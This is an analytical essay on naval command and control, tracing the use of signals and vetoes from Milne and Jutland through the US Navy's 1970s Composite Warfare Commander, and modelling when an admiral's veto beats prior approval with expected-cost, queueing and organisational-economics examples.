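London did not interfere with Troubridge that night, but the next day it accidentally interfered with Milne. According to Miller's timetable of the signals, Milne received an order at 12:58 on 8 August to begin hostilities against Austria, with which Britain was not at war. The cancellation reached him at 14:50, followed by a warning that the situation was critical. He replied that in view of the first message he was not following the *Goeben* into the Aegean. London had his reply by 18:15. At 02:00 on 9 August the duty officer in the War Room noted that a cancellation had gone out and that Milne would no doubt send something further soon. The Admiralty did not tell Milne to continue the chase until 12:50 that afternoon, more than eighteen hours after his reply arrived. The *Goeben* did not leave her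 anchorage in the Aegean until dawn on 10 August, and then escaped to Constantinople.

Each of these messages took about an hour to arrive, which was quick enough to correct the mistake the same evening. But no one in London was paying enough attention to notice what the error had done, and the same inattention would defeat a veto.

The German naval staff also used wireless, redirecting Rear Admiral Souchon, the *Goeben*'s commander, to Constantinople on 3 August while he was at sea, according to 1914-1918-online. HistoryNet reports that when Berlin later told him to expect no Austrian help, he decided for himself to go to Constantinople and force the Ottomans into the war. His superiors had given him information and a purpose but left the decision to him.

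### Jutland and the return to Nelson

At Jutland on 31 May 1916, Admiral Jellicoe commanded more than a hundred British ships against the German fleet. The Marine Corps Association's *Nothing Wrong with ‘Our System’* says his fleet sent a signal every 67 seconds during daylight, while Nelson had directed Trafalgar with three. The comparison is a little unfair, because Jellicoe's fleet would have needed many more signals under any admiral. It was several times larger than Nelson's 27 ships of the line and moved at around 20 knots, while Nelson's ships approached at walking pace.

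Clarity blames wireless for the disappointing result. It argues that wireless let Jellicoe centralise command further than any earlier admiral could, and that subordinates lost initiative because they feared their superiors knew something they did not.

Andrew Gordon's *The Rules of the Game*, the best-known study of command at Jutland, points to a different cause. The Strategist summarises Gordon's argument as being that an over-controlling approach to tactics produced a fleet that could not cope with real combat. Gordon traces this approach to the Victorian navy, before wireless. In one of his main examples, Vice-Admiral Beatty turned his battlecruisers towards the enemy, but the four powerful battleships supporting him missed the flag signal in the smoke. Their admiral could see Beatty turning but, with no order to turn, held his course for several minutes and so entered the battle late.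 The same choice, whether to act without an order, had arisen at Cape St Vincent 119 years earlier. Gordon's explanation fits the Jutland episode better than Clarity's does.

Wireless did more damage through the Admiralty's handling of intelligence. British codebreakers in a section called Room 40 were reading German naval signals. Around midday an operations officer asked them where the German flagship's call sign was, and they correctly answered that it was in port. The codebreakers knew that the German commander habitually left his call sign ashore when he sailed, but the officer did not ask what their answer meant. The Admiralty then told Jellicoe that the flagship was still in harbour, and a few hours later he met the whole German fleet at sea.

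That night the Admiralty sent Jellicoe the enemy's course for home. It was right this time, but he didn't trust it. The codebreakers had also read a German request for airships to scout a particular passage at dawn, which would have confirmed the route, but the Admiralty never sent it on. Some British captains at the rear of the fleet saw German battleships crossing behind them and didn't report it, apparently because they assumed Jellicoe knew. The Germans got home. Jellicoe held the authority, but London and these captains knew more than he did about the Germans' movements and told him too little.

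The Royal Navy spent much of the next twenty years trying to recover Nelson's methods, and The Strategist treats the Battle of the River Plate in December 1939 as a result of that effort. The day before three British cruisers met the heavier German *Graf Spee*, Commodore Harwood told his captains that they would attack at once in two divisions and should act without further orders to keep a good gun range. They did so in the battle. Harwood had far better radio than Jellicoe but sent fewer orders, which is evidence against the view that radio determines how centralised command is.

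### Convoy PQ 17

The Admiralty's leaders did not always follow the reform. In July 1942 convoy PQ 17 was carrying supplies to northern Russia, and the First Sea Lord, Admiral Pound, feared an attack by the German battleship *Tirpitz*. His intelligence staff thought the ship had not yet sailed but could not prove it. On the evening of 4 July Pound sent three signals within half an hour, ordering the supporting cruisers to withdraw at high speed, the convoy to disperse, and then the convoy to scatter.

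The signals gave almost no reasons, and the officers on the spot inferred from their urgency that German warships were about to appear. The escort commander, Jack Broome, therefore took his destroyers to join the cruisers, expecting a fight, and the merchant ships went on nearly undefended. By the usual count, German aircraft and submarines sank 24 of the 35 merchant ships, including three they had hit before the order to scatter. The *Tirpitz* put to sea on 5 July, after the convoy had scattered, and turned back the same day. Clarity's essay, which relies here on the naval historian Norman Friedman, attributes the losses to submarines alone and mistakenly says the *Tirpitz* never sailed.

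PQ 17 is the standard example of interference from a distance, and a fair one, but Pound had a reason to take the decision himself. The Admiralty held decoded German messages that it could not share freely with every escort without risking the secret. Friedman's *Network-Centric Warfare* treats the picture that a headquarters assembles from such sources, more than the radio itself, as what changed naval war. If the fullest picture is ashore, there is a case for deciding there. Pound's error was to send an order with neither the evidence nor his doubts about it, so Broome could not judge whether the order still made sense.

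Central control from ashore also had successes in the same war. The Admiralty's submarine trackers steered many Atlantic convoys around waiting U-boats, which no escort commander could have done from a destroyer. Admiral Dönitz directed groups of German U-boats by radio from headquarters, and they sank a great deal of shipping. But his method required the boats to keep transmitting, which let the Allies locate them and, for long periods, read their messages.

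### American admirals and one set of radios

In January 1941 Admiral Ernest King, then commander of the US Atlantic Fleet, complained that senior officers had got into the habit of telling subordinates "how" to do a task as well as "what" to do. Clarity uses King's message to argue that the US Navy entered the war with the same bad habit as the British. Two episodes from 1942 support this. During a raid on the Marshall Islands, Admiral Nimitz, who had no direct knowledge of the fighting, urged Vice Admiral Halsey to exploit the situation and expand his operations. Halsey ignored him. Off Guadalcanal in November, an American commander tried to control a night battle by radioing rapid orders on course and gunfire. According to the Naval War College's review, the orders broke up his force and contributed to American ships firing on one another.

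Two years later, before the battle of Surigao Strait, Captain Coward of a destroyer squadron radioed Rear Admiral Oldendorf, who was not his commander, that he planned a torpedo attack if the Japanese came from the south. Clarity treats this as a subordinate announcing his intention. But Coward also wrote "With your approval I will submit plan shortly", and Oldendorf approved fifteen minutes later. This exchange is closer to command by consent. Waiting for approval didn't delay the attack, which was still about seven hours away.

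Clarity's strongest point is that American command changed between Guadalcanal and Surigao Strait, although American radio hardly did. In November 1944 the Navy put the new approach into its *War Instructions*, which made seniors responsible for explaining their intent and told subordinates to depart from orders when that would serve the intent better. If one set of radios supported both ways of working, the radios can't explain the change. The comparison is imperfect, because by 1944 ships had better radar and officers had learned a lot from two more years of combat.

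The change did not hold everywhere either. On the morning after Surigao Strait, Nimitz, in Hawaii, radioed Halsey to ask where his battleships were. Halsey had taken them north after Japanese carriers, while Vice Admiral Kinkaid, commanding the neighbouring fleet, believed the battleships were guarding a strait to the south. An American operator had added an unrelated phrase to the message to confuse enemy codebreakers, and Halsey's staff left it in, so the question looked like a rebuke. Halsey turned most of his battleships around about an hour later and arrived too late to be of use. Nimitz had not given an order, but a subordinate can take a question from a distant superior as one, so an admiral who supervises by veto has to be careful about what he asks.

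### Radar, computers and satellites

From late 1942 American warships had a combat information centre, a compartment where sailors plotted radar contacts and radio reports together. This moved some authority from the captain to the officers in the centre. He could no longer see the battle from the bridge, so they judged which contacts mattered and often directed fighters or guns themselves while he listened.

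A sailor plotting by hand can follow at most twelve aircraft if each position takes five seconds to mark and needs updating once a minute. Jets flew faster, so their plotted positions went out of date sooner. In the early 1960s the US Navy introduced the Naval Tactical Data System, which used shipboard computers to store the tracks and display them on screens. Automatic radio data links copied the tracks from one ship's computer to another's, so the admiral in the carrier and the captain of a distant cruiser could see much the same picture within seconds.

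Sharing the same picture weakened the case for both central control and delegation. A captain who sees what the admiral sees has less reason to wait for someone better informed, but the admiral also has less reason to leave the matter to the officer on the spot, because the screen shows what that officer is looking at. Satellites later extended this shared picture to headquarters ashore. Their links worked at almost any hour, whereas long-range radio had varied with conditions in the upper atmosphere.

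The number of decisions also grew. Suppose an admiral decides personally on each of twenty approaching aircraft and needs a minute for each. If radar detects them 200 nautical miles away, flying at 480 knots, they arrive in twenty-five minutes, and the admiral has time for all twenty. If they fly twice as fast, they arrive in twelve and a half minutes, and the admiral has time for only twelve. A faster data link doesn't shorten the time the admiral needs to think, and it makes the problem worse by bringing in more contacts to decide on.

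The technological explanation is partly right, because overload gives admirals a good reason to delegate. But overload doesn't make them delegate. Jellicoe at Jutland and the American commander off Guadalcanal both had more decisions than they could handle, and both kept issuing orders.

A president can direct a battle from a distance when there are few decisions to make. In May 1975 Cambodian forces seized an American merchant ship, the *Mayaguez*, and President Ford and his advisers directed much of the response from the White House. Ford had ordered aircraft to stop boats moving between the mainland and the island where the ship lay. A pilot reported a fishing boat with what looked like Westerners on deck. The report went up the chain of command to a meeting of the National Security Council, and Ford decided that the pilot should not sink the boat. The ship's crew was aboard the fishing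 boat, so Ford's intervention probably saved about forty lives.

The same links served Washington less well over the next two days. Officials didn't know where the boat had taken the crew, and Ford approved a Marine assault on the island, where none of them were. After the Cambodians had released the crew, Washington ordered offensive operations to stop. Helicopters carrying reinforcements turned back while the first Marines were still under heavy fire, and set out again only after the Marines' commander on the island persuaded his superiors that he needed the men. Forty-one American servicemen died in the operation, 23 of them in a helicopter crash in Thailand beforehand. Ford could make a good decision about one boat from a single clear report, but reports of the fighting on the island were too numerous and arrived too late for anyone in Washington to follow it.

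### Networks since 1990

Since the 1990s the American armed forces have connected sensors, weapons and headquarters in shared data networks, and the old worry about interference has returned. Clarity repeats a story from the writer Peter W. Singer about a four-star general who watched two hours of live drone video, ordered a strike on two insurgent leaders and chose the size of the bomb. Clarity asks what the general neglected during those two hours, and how the pilot could learn to make decisions if someone else made them. In a reply to a reader, Clarity described himself as "a huge fan" of better communications, but he argues that the Navy has let them shape its habits of command when it should have fitted them to habits it already valued.

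Simonetti and Tripodi (2020) similarly warn in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* that a commander who can reach almost every unit may stop guiding subordinates like a coach and start moving them like chess pieces. If officials in the capital can speak directly to the people fighting, the headquarters in between may have nothing left to do. But their own historical account suggests that this is not inevitable. Between the world wars, the German army adopted radio within a doctrine that already required junior leaders to decide for themselves, and used it to share information and coordinate as well as to pass orders.

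The evidence for modern micromanagement is thin. Singer's general is an anecdote from a war on land against an enemy who could not threaten the headquarters or its communications. A general can spend two hours on one building only when little else is happening. Simonetti and Tripodi mostly write about what "may" follow. Neither article reports how often senior officers overrule their subordinates, or compares results when they do and when they don't. The opposite danger has had less attention. Senior officers can see a subordinate heading towards a needless escalation and say nothing, out of respect for the principle of delegation. In a crisis short of war, that could do more harm than meddling.

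The Strategist warns that, with networks, centralisation can start from below. Commanders at sea complain that their superiors micromanage them, the article says, but also become reluctant to act without asking first. A captain who expects the admiral always to be available has a reason to ask. Commanders behaved in much the same way in the manoeuvres before 1914.

Any link that lets an admiral supervise a subordinate and veto decisions also lets the admiral take over. The speed of the link can't explain which happens. Nelson planned to command by exception using flags, while the White House used modern radio to make individual decisions about the *Mayaguez*. The number of decisions needed at once seems to matter more, along with what seniors and subordinates have agreed and practised beforehand. By the 1970s the US Navy had links that could support either method, and it had to choose between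 them.

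## Why did the US Navy create the arrangement in the 1970s?

US Navy Captain P. J. Doerr credits the Composite Warfare Commander to Captain Stuart Landersman in *CWC Revisited*, which the U.S. Naval Institute published in April 1986. Landersman commanded Destroyer Squadron 23, was the first head of the Pacific Fleet's tactical training group, and in the late 1970s was that fleet's leading authority on hunting submarines with surface ships. Doerr had run antisubmarine warfare from the carrier *Midway* in the early 1980s, and he wrote to defend the arrangement against its critics, so his account is well informed but partisan.

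For decades the Navy had put one officer, known by the call sign "Alpha Whiskey", in charge of antiair warfare across a force, under the OTC. Landersman extended the idea to submarines and surface ships. According to Doerr, Landersman wanted senior, experienced officers running each part of a modern battle.

It is hard to explain the construct by the speed of missiles alone, because the fastest fight, against aircraft and missiles, already had its own commander. Landersman's change was to delegate the two slower fights.

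### Junior officers in charge of the sea fight

Doerr's explanation is mostly about rank. After Vietnam, admirals and their staffs concentrated on attacking targets ashore and informally left the fights against submarines and ships to the carrier that served as flagship. The carrier's captain was preoccupied with launching and landing aircraft safely, so the work fell to junior officers in two compartments, one for submarines and one for surface ships, who tracked the enemy with little senior guidance. If Doerr is right, admirals had already delegated these fights before Landersman's reform, but by neglect and to people too junior for the job. The reform moved the delegated authority up to a more senior officer.

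The lack of a senior antisubmarine commander was fairly new. From the late 1950s, the Navy deployed separate carriers for attacking the shore and for hunting submarines, each with specialised aircraft. The antisubmarine carriers had a group commander whose main job was hunting submarines. Those carriers and group commanders disappeared after the early 1970s. The attack carriers took over the hunt with their own antisubmarine aircraft, but they did not get a second admiral to run it. The most senior and experienced person left to run it was usually the commodore of the destroyer squadron.

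Admiral James Holloway, who headed the Navy from 1974 to 1978, then made the combination permanent. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Admiral James L. Holloway III*, he reorganised the fleet into battle groups that integrated carriers, cruisers and submarines in single tactical units. One admiral now had to deal with threats that the Navy had previously divided between specialised forces, and this was the job that Landersman proposed to divide. The battle group didn't require Landersman's solution, since an admiral could have used a larger staff instead.

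The Navy was also buying Harpoon, a missile that lets a warship attack another ship far beyond the range of its guns, while its carrier pilots were improving their own tactics for sinking ships, so somebody had to decide whether a missile or an aircraft would attack a given target. Doerr recalls that even the Navy's tactical innovators had trouble distinguishing the fight against enemy ships, which aircraft could also conduct, from whatever their own surface ships did.

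### The Soviet fleet

Fighting at sea had become an urgent concern because the Soviet Navy was growing while the American one was shrinking. *Zumwalt, Holloway, and the Soviet Navy Threat* (Kuehn, 2022) reports that the number of Soviet platforms able to launch missiles rose from 227 in 1960 to 723 in 1970. The US fleet had 512 active warships around the time Holloway took over, and 477 by 1976. His predecessor, Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, put the chance of winning a conventional war at sea at 45 percent in 1971 and lower the next year.

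Project Sixty, a plan Zumwalt signed in September 1970, had already moved control of the sea ahead of attacks on the shore in the Navy's priorities, second only to nuclear deterrence. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, Soviet and American warships shadowed each other in the eastern Mediterranean. Kuehn quotes an American pilot who remembered a Soviet destroyer opening its missile doors and pointing them at his carrier: "we had nothing to counter it". Soviet exercises in the same period used hundreds of ships to rehearse attacks on carriers.

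These events explain why the Navy wanted experienced officers in the sea fight again, but not why it divided command by type of threat or let subordinates act without asking first, subject to the admiral's veto. The usual explanation for both choices is a lack of time.

### How much time a missile leaves

Gillespie, Lesher and colleagues (1992) give the standard explanation in *Composite Warfare and The Amphibians*. Fast aircraft carrying antiship missiles required ever quicker decisions, so the Navy let functional commanders act subject only to a veto. The four writers, three Marine captains and one Army captain, were students at a Marine Corps school and wrote well after the Navy created the arrangement. They describe the "original impulse" in one passage as speeding up decisions and in another as integrating the many weapons and sensors on modern ships. The second reason is closer to Doerr's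 account.

Simple geometry shows how little time a low-flying missile leaves. A ship's radar can't see far past the horizon, although the atmosphere bends its beam slightly and extends its reach. With heights in metres and distance in kilometres, a common approximation is:

distance at first sight ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

For a radar 15 metres above the water and a missile flying at 5 metres, the radar horizon is 4.12 × (3.87 + 2.24), or about 25 kilometres. At 300 metres a second, just below the speed of sound, the missile covers that distance in about 84 seconds.

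The crew needs some of those seconds to recognise the radar contact as a missile, and their own weapon takes more to reach it. A half-minute exchange with the admiral would use more than a third of the time.

The loss of the British destroyer *Sheffield* in the Falklands War shows that such numbers are realistic. U.S. Naval Institute's *Professional Notes* (1985) reports that an Argentine pilot fired an Exocet missile at the ship in 1982 from about 25 miles, and that it flew only six feet above the water at close to the speed of sound. If the miles are nautical, the flight would have lasted about two and a half minutes at 300 metres a second. A radar 15 metres above the water would first detect a missile that low at about 21.5 kilometres, which leaves 72 seconds. The loss of the *Sheffield* can't have inspired the CWC, because Landersman had already proposed it, but the Navy had been worried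 about missiles of this kind since at least the wars of 1971 and 1973.

The wider battle is much slower. Doerr writes that modern weapons would cut the time for decisions to "tens of minutes" in a war against the Soviet Union, fought across the Norwegian Sea or a large part of the northwest Pacific. The same formula gives a similar figure for bombers. An aircraft flying at 10,000 metres comes over the horizon of a radar mounted 15 metres above the sea at about 430 kilometres, and at 250 metres a second it needs more than 28 minutes to arrive. Not every ship's radar can detect an aircraft that far away, but a radar aircraft sent out ahead could.

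An admiral has time to use a veto in 28 minutes but hardly in 84 seconds, when the ships depend on pre-planned responses. The threat of sea-skimming missiles therefore supports full delegation, even though it is the most dramatic argument for command by negation. The veto is better suited to the slower outer battle, in which the force tries to sink enemy ships or shoot down bombers before they fire.

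Doerr argued for delegating there more because of the number of decisions than because of the speed of any one of them. Submarines, surface ships and bombers might attack together or in quick succession, and he thought no one person could control the response in detail, even with help from staff and computers. The number of decisions also helps explain why the slower fights needed their own commanders, even though they allowed more time for each decision. Soviet submarines and surface ships carried missiles too, so failing to find one of these vessels in time could turn a slow fight into an 84-second one.

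The Navy did not want subordinates to wait for approval because missiles were fast and many attacks could come at once, but the lack of senior officers in the sea fight better explains why Landersman created the particular posts he did.

### Too much information, and the risk of losing the flagship

A third explanation is that sensors were producing more data than one commander could absorb. *Command and Control in the Fleet Battle Group*, a naval officer's thesis (Kennedy, 1986), cites a 1978 study by Streufert of simulated military decisions. People made the best decisions when information reached them about every three minutes, and noticeably worse ones when it came every two minutes or every six. The best rate works out to about twenty reports an hour, far fewer than a battle group under attack would produce.

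The experiments support dividing the work, but they aren't evidence that anyone created the CWC for this reason. Kennedy mentions the CWC only as one organisation designed with the problems of tactical warfare in mind, and complains that most development was still aimed at technological solutions. Doerr also describes a different failure in the 1970s, when the carrier had people watching the data on submarines and ships but they were too junior to do enough with it.

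Early practice only partly fits CNA's explanation that the Navy wanted a command structure that could survive damage. The US Seventh Fleet, in the western Pacific, soon required its antisubmarine commanders to sail aboard the carrier unless they had permission to go elsewhere, which meant that more of the leadership could be lost in an attack on one ship.

### The manual and the exercises

The Navy set out the construct in a manual, NWP 10-1, and then reorganized its other tactical manuals to match. To show why this was needed, Commander George Galdorisi, in an article on the same U.S. Naval Institute page as Doerr's, imagines a new antisubmarine commander who asks for the relevant manuals and receives a dozen on different classes of ship, half a dozen on aircraft, and a heap of memos and notes. These explained how to use each ship or aircraft, but the commander needed to know how to fight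 submarines with all of them.

The new series gave each warfare commander a manual. All the manuals began with staff organisation, then covered preparation, communications and tactics. This common layout saved time because a staff might handle submarines one week and surface ships the next. Another volume covered submarines, patrol aircraft and other forces that supported a battle group but did not normally belong to it.

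The Navy had not settled on a fixed list of posts. Galdorisi counts four warfare commanders, including one for electronic warfare, while Gillespie and colleagues later list electronic warfare under a coordinator rather than a commander. By 1986 the Navy had also added a strike warfare commander to direct the carrier's air attacks, which Doerr attributes to a renewed emphasis on attacking targets ashore.

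The construct's main tests were Pacific Fleet exercises in 1981, 1983 and 1985. Doerr says they validated it, as far as anyone could tell from the reports. This is fairly weak evidence, because he gives no results and doesn't say whether the fleet tried the same battles under another form of command. He also admits that the Navy had rarely tested the construct in realistic conditions. The Atlantic Fleet had held fewer exercises with several carriers, which he attributes to the difficulty of moving battle groups between the US Atlantic and European commands and to allied navies' reservations about the CWC.

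### Captain Powers's objections

Captain R. C. Powers, who commanded Destroyer Squadron 17, was the critic Doerr had most in mind. Powers made much of his case in *Come Back Little Beaver*, published by the U.S. Naval Institute in 1984, and returned to it in *Commanding the Offense* in October 1985. "Little Beavers" was the wartime nickname of Destroyer Squadron 23, famous for aggressive attacks by ships that had trained together. Landersman, who invented the CWC, had commanded that squadron, but Powers thought the CWC was helping to destroy squadrons of that kind.

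In 1984 Powers credited the construct with making better use of the carrier's aircraft, organising planning well, speeding up reactions and creating a "defensive citadel" around the carrier. But he argued that three of these four benefits disappear when destroyers operate by themselves, because they have no air wing to manage, the ships are few enough for one officer to delegate easily, and their aim is to attack. He therefore thought such a squadron needed a different organisation.

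Doerr largely conceded that the CWC often meant too much organisation and delegation in single battle groups, where the Navy had worked out its details. Many officers believed a good admiral could manage a carrier and five escorts with his own staff. Doerr blamed the way the fleet had applied the CWC. An admiral could keep some functions personally, and even a force with several carriers usually needed only one of each main warfare commander. He also denied that the CWC had caused the large number of formatted messages that critics complained about. The Navy had borrowed a short form of operation order from the British to reduce paperwork, and the messages grew long again when better communications removed the limit on their length.

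The charge of a defensive bias was harder to answer. In a letter in U.S. Naval Institute's *Comment and Discussion* (1985), Commander Christopher Johnson reports Powers's argument that the CWC suffered because it was defensive in nature and origin. Doerr replied that destroying enemy ships, submarines and aircraft at sea is itself offensive, citing the sinking of Japanese carriers at Midway in 1942. That is a fair point about what counts as offensive, but Powers was also asking whether the organisation encouraged anyone to seek such a battle. Gillespie and colleagues later agreed with Powers, pointing out that the three original commanders all had "anti" in their titles and so reacted to threats. They feared that an admiral concerned with defending the carrier would neglect a landing force ashore, and cited difficulties in Grenada and Beirut. Adding a strike warfare commander reduced this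 bias but did not remove it.

Powers and Doerr also disagreed about initiative. Doerr denied that delegation and command by exception discouraged it in subordinates, because each warfare commander left much of the execution to individual ships. Johnson thought the CWC fundamentally sound, but he agreed with Powers that few warfare commanders sent ships off in small groups with meaningful independent tasks. Neither side offered evidence beyond experience. But Doerr's description of the procedures doesn't refute Johnson's account of the practice, since an admiral can delegate generously to a warfare commander who then controls every ship closely.

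Johnson wanted to divide the battle by distance. An aviator in the carrier would command the area beyond about 60 nautical miles, where aircraft do most of the fighting. Closer in, one surface officer would handle air defence and another would handle both submarines and ships. Each commander would then deal with one kind of problem at one pace. The weakness of this plan is that responsibility for incoming bombers would change hands at the boundary, just as the attack became most dangerous. Bombers flying at 480 knots cross the last 60 miles in seven and a half minutes. Doerr preferred to divide by function, and the Navy kept that division, although the modern sea combat commander handles both submarines and ships, much as one of Johnson's inner commanders would have.

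The last dispute was over where to station the squadron commander. Powers wanted him in a destroyer, among his own ships and free to lead some of them away from the carrier. He thought that a commander aboard the carrier did essentially staff work, and that gathering most of the senior officers in one ship made the chain of command more fragile. Doerr dismissed the complaint about staff work as largely a matter of words and perks, and suspected that many surface officers just wanted their old post of screen commander back. Powers had asked for that post, but Doerr's objections did not answer his argument about fragility.

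Doerr's better argument was that most destroyers had poor communications, while the carrier had extra radio links to patrol aircraft and submarines. An antisubmarine commander in the carrier could also question aircrews as they returned from a search and plan face to face with the admiral. Doerr added that the doctrine didn't require anyone to sail in the carrier, and that a cruiser was the best place for the air defence commander. Several antisubmarine commanders stayed in their destroyers, and the Seventh Fleet gave permission fairly readily to those with a good reason.

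## When is a veto better than prior approval?

Powers and Doerr both argued from experience, and neither tried to work out what an admiral's check on a subordinate is worth. A simple model with invented numbers can at least illustrate what the answer depends on.

### Mistakes against delay

A subordinate proposes an action, such as firing at a radar contact. Let q be the chance that the action is wrong and L the cost if it goes ahead anyway. Under command by consent, the admiral examines the proposal first and catches a wrong one with probability c, but the force pays a cost D for waiting. Under command by negation nobody waits, and the admiral stops a wrong action in time with probability v. The expected costs are:

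consent: qL(1 − c) + D

negation: qL(1 − v)

Negation is therefore better when:

qL(c − v) < D

The left side is the harm from mistakes that approval would have caught and a veto would miss. If a veto catches as many mistakes as approval does, negation is better whenever waiting does any harm. If the veto always comes too late, v is zero and negation amounts to full delegation, which is still better than prior approval when qLc is less than D.

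Suppose that in wartime a ship's radar picks up a fast contact just above the waves, about a minute and a half away. Assume a 1 percent chance that it is an airliner with 200 people aboard, which is a high estimate because airliners don't fly at wave height. If requiring approval would prevent that mistake 80 percent of the time and a veto 10 percent, relying on the veto would add 0.01 × 200 × 0.7, or 1.4 deaths on average. But a half-minute exchange with the admiral raises the chance that the ship is hit by 20 percentage points. If a hit kills 20 people, waiting would add about 4 deaths on average, so the ship should fire without asking.

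Now suppose the aircraft from the first example appears in peacetime, 80 miles out and silent on the radio, with five minutes left to decide. The air defence commander has some reason for suspicion, so we put the chance that firing would be wrong at only 50 percent. With more time to object, the veto now catches half of all mistakes, while approval still catches 80 percent. Relying on the veto therefore adds 0.5 × 200 × 0.3, or 30, expected deaths. Waiting half a minute for approval raises the chance of a hit by 2 percentage points if the aircraft is hostile, which adds only 0.2 expected deaths. The commander should ask first, even if the chance of a mistake is only 10 percent, in which case the veto adds 6 expected deaths and waiting adds about 0.4.

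The airliner holds the same number of people in both cases. The results differ because a mistake is fifty times as likely in peacetime, while delay does a twentieth as much harm. The veto works better in peacetime than in the missile case, because a slow approach gives the admiral time to use it. But the admiral still shouldn't rely on it in peacetime, because the slow approach also means that asking first does little harm. Command by negation is the right rule in the missile case, where there is less time to ask.

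The missile result is also sensitive to the chance that the contact is an airliner. If that chance rose above about 3 percent, prior approval would be the better rule even with 90 seconds left. The people who write the pre-planned response decide what a contact must do before a crew may treat it as a missile, and they probably prevent more mistakes than the admiral can with a veto.

The model leaves out the possibility that an admiral wrongly refuses a sound proposal, which can happen under either rule. It also treats D and q as fixed, but D grows when the admiral is busy, and q may depend on how careful the subordinate is, which may in turn depend on who makes the final decision.

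### When requests queue

An admiral who has enough time on average for every decision can still fall far behind. Suppose that requests for approval arrive at random, λ of them a minute on average, and that the admiral can settle μ a minute. A standard result in queueing theory gives the average time from request to answer:

W = 1 / (μ − λ)

If the admiral can settle 2 requests a minute and receives 1.8, each request takes an average of 1 / (2 − 1.8), or five minutes. Deciding takes half a minute, and the request spends the other four and a half waiting while the admiral handles earlier ones. On average nine requests are pending, even though the admiral is idle a tenth of the time. Random arrivals come in bunches, and an admiral with so little spare capacity clears each bunch slowly.

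The last column below uses the five minutes that the air defence commander had for the doubtful aircraft.

| Requests per minute | Average time to an answer | Share that take longer than five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 minute | under 1% |
| 1.5 | 2 minutes | 8% |
| 1.8 | 5 minutes | 37% |
| 1.9 | 10 minutes | 61% |
| 2.0 or more | Grows without limit | Approaches 100% |

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate. Decision times average half a minute and follow an exponential distribution, with many quick decisions and a few long ones. It also assumes that one admiral handles the requests in the order they arrive, that no request lapses, and that the process runs long enough for the queue to reach a steady state.

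Most of these assumptions fail in a battle, which can make the wait shorter or longer. If every decision took exactly half a minute, the average time to an answer would fall from five minutes to two and three-quarters. An admiral can also take the urgent requests first, though the others then wait longer. But attackers try to arrive together. If ten contacts appear at once and each decision takes half a minute, the tenth answer takes five minutes even if the admiral had been idle.

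The admiral can still be overloaded under command by negation. Overload would raise D under consent, but under negation it lowers v. Actions go ahead on time, and the admiral misses more of the mistakes. In the first example, a shot announced at 70 miles left a veto window of three and three-quarter minutes. If announcements arrived at 1.8 a minute and the admiral examined them all in order, 47 percent of the verdicts would come too late.

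The advantage of negation is that the admiral can skip routine announcements, while under consent even a routine request needs an answer. If half the announcements are routine and the admiral can recognise them at a glance, 0.9 a minute are left to examine. The average time to a verdict falls to about 55 seconds, and fewer than 2 percent of verdicts come too late. Being able to skip announcements seems a stronger argument for negation in a busy battle than the speed of any single missile, though it depends on the admiral correctly judging which ones are routine.

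### What economists add

An overloaded admiral can also clear the queue by approving requests without reading them. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior who knows too little to judge a proposal does best to accept it, because an alternative chosen blindly could be worse. The subordinate then has real authority, even though the superior keeps formal authority.

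In their model the superior learns the facts with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. The best option is worth B to the superior, and the subordinate's favourite is worth a fraction α of that. Leaving out the cost of finding things out, the superior can expect:

if the superior keeps the right to decide: EB + (1 − E)eαB

if the subordinate has it: eαB + (1 − e)EB

If B is 100, α is 0.8, E is 0.5 and e is 0.4, the superior gets 66 by keeping the right to decide and 62 by giving it away. But subordinates have more reason to learn the facts when they know that nobody will overrule them, and if e rises to 0.8, delegation yields 74. A commodore, for example, has little reason to study a sonar contact for an hour if the admiral is likely to rewrite the plan.

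Aghion and Tirole also describe an arrangement close to command by negation, which they call contingent delegation. The subordinate starts without approval, and the superior may later review the action and stop it, with some loss. A sensible superior intervenes only when the mistake would do more harm than stopping it. This suits a helicopter flying to the wrong contact, because the admiral can recall it and lose only some fuel and time. A missile launch has to be reviewed beforehand, so the arrangement suits it poorly.

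Subordinates whose goals differ enough from their superior's may also withhold information that would help the superior overrule them. A captain who sends an UNODIR report one minute before acting does something similar by leaving the superior little time to overrule him.

Dessein (2002) concludes in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* that a superior does better to delegate to a better-informed subordinate than to take advice and then decide, as long as their aims don't differ too much relative to the superior's uncertainty. This looks bad for command by negation, because keeping a veto usually makes the superior worse off unless the conflict of aims is extreme.

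The veto in these economic models is closer to command by consent than to the Navy's command by negation, because nothing happens until the superior accepts or rejects the subordinate's proposal. The superior always has time to answer, so silence has no meaning. *Veto-Based Delegation* (Mylovanov, 2004) illustrates the difference with two procedures of the British Parliament. Under the affirmative procedure, a rule made under delegated powers needs Parliament's explicit approval. Under the negative procedure, the rule becomes law unless Parliament disapproves within 40 days. Mylovanov counts both as vetoes. The economic results therefore bear on how a veto changes what subordinates propose, but they leave out the time limit, which matters so much at sea.

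Mylovanov's main example shows how a veto can distort proposals. The right amount of force lies on a scale from 0 to 1, and only the captain knows it. The admiral wants to use exactly that amount, but the captain always wants 0.2 more. If the admiral vetoes the captain's proposal, a fixed default applies, say 0.5. If the captain honestly proposes 0.7, the admiral can work out that the right amount is 0.5 and veto the proposal to get it. A captain who foresees this will propose something else, and the admiral can no longer learn the right amount from the proposals.

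Now suppose the default is 0.8. Every honest proposal below 0.8 suits the admiral better than the default, so the admiral has no reason to veto it and the captain has no reason to disguise anything. The admiral usually gets 0.2 too much force, but the total never exceeds 0.8. Mylovanov proves that, with the right default, a veto can reproduce any result the superior could get by listing the permitted decisions in advance. The exception is a subordinate who leans towards too much when little is needed and too little when much is needed.

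The choice of default also helps explain why Dessein disagrees with Marino's *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication* (2007). Dessein takes the default as given. On the scale above, with a default of 0.4, full delegation beats a veto for any captain whose bias is 0.2 or less. In Marino's model, the superior approves or rejects each project before it starts, and this can beat delegation however far the two parties' aims differ. It does so when the prospect of rejection makes the subordinate drop poor projects that would otherwise go ahead, and such projects are common enough.

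An admiral at sea can amend a plan as well as forbid it. Mylovanov would recommend less freedom, because in his model a superior who can substitute several different decisions overrules too often, which leaves both sides worse off. For example, if an admiral cuts every plan by a fifth, subordinates will presumably start padding their plans to compensate.

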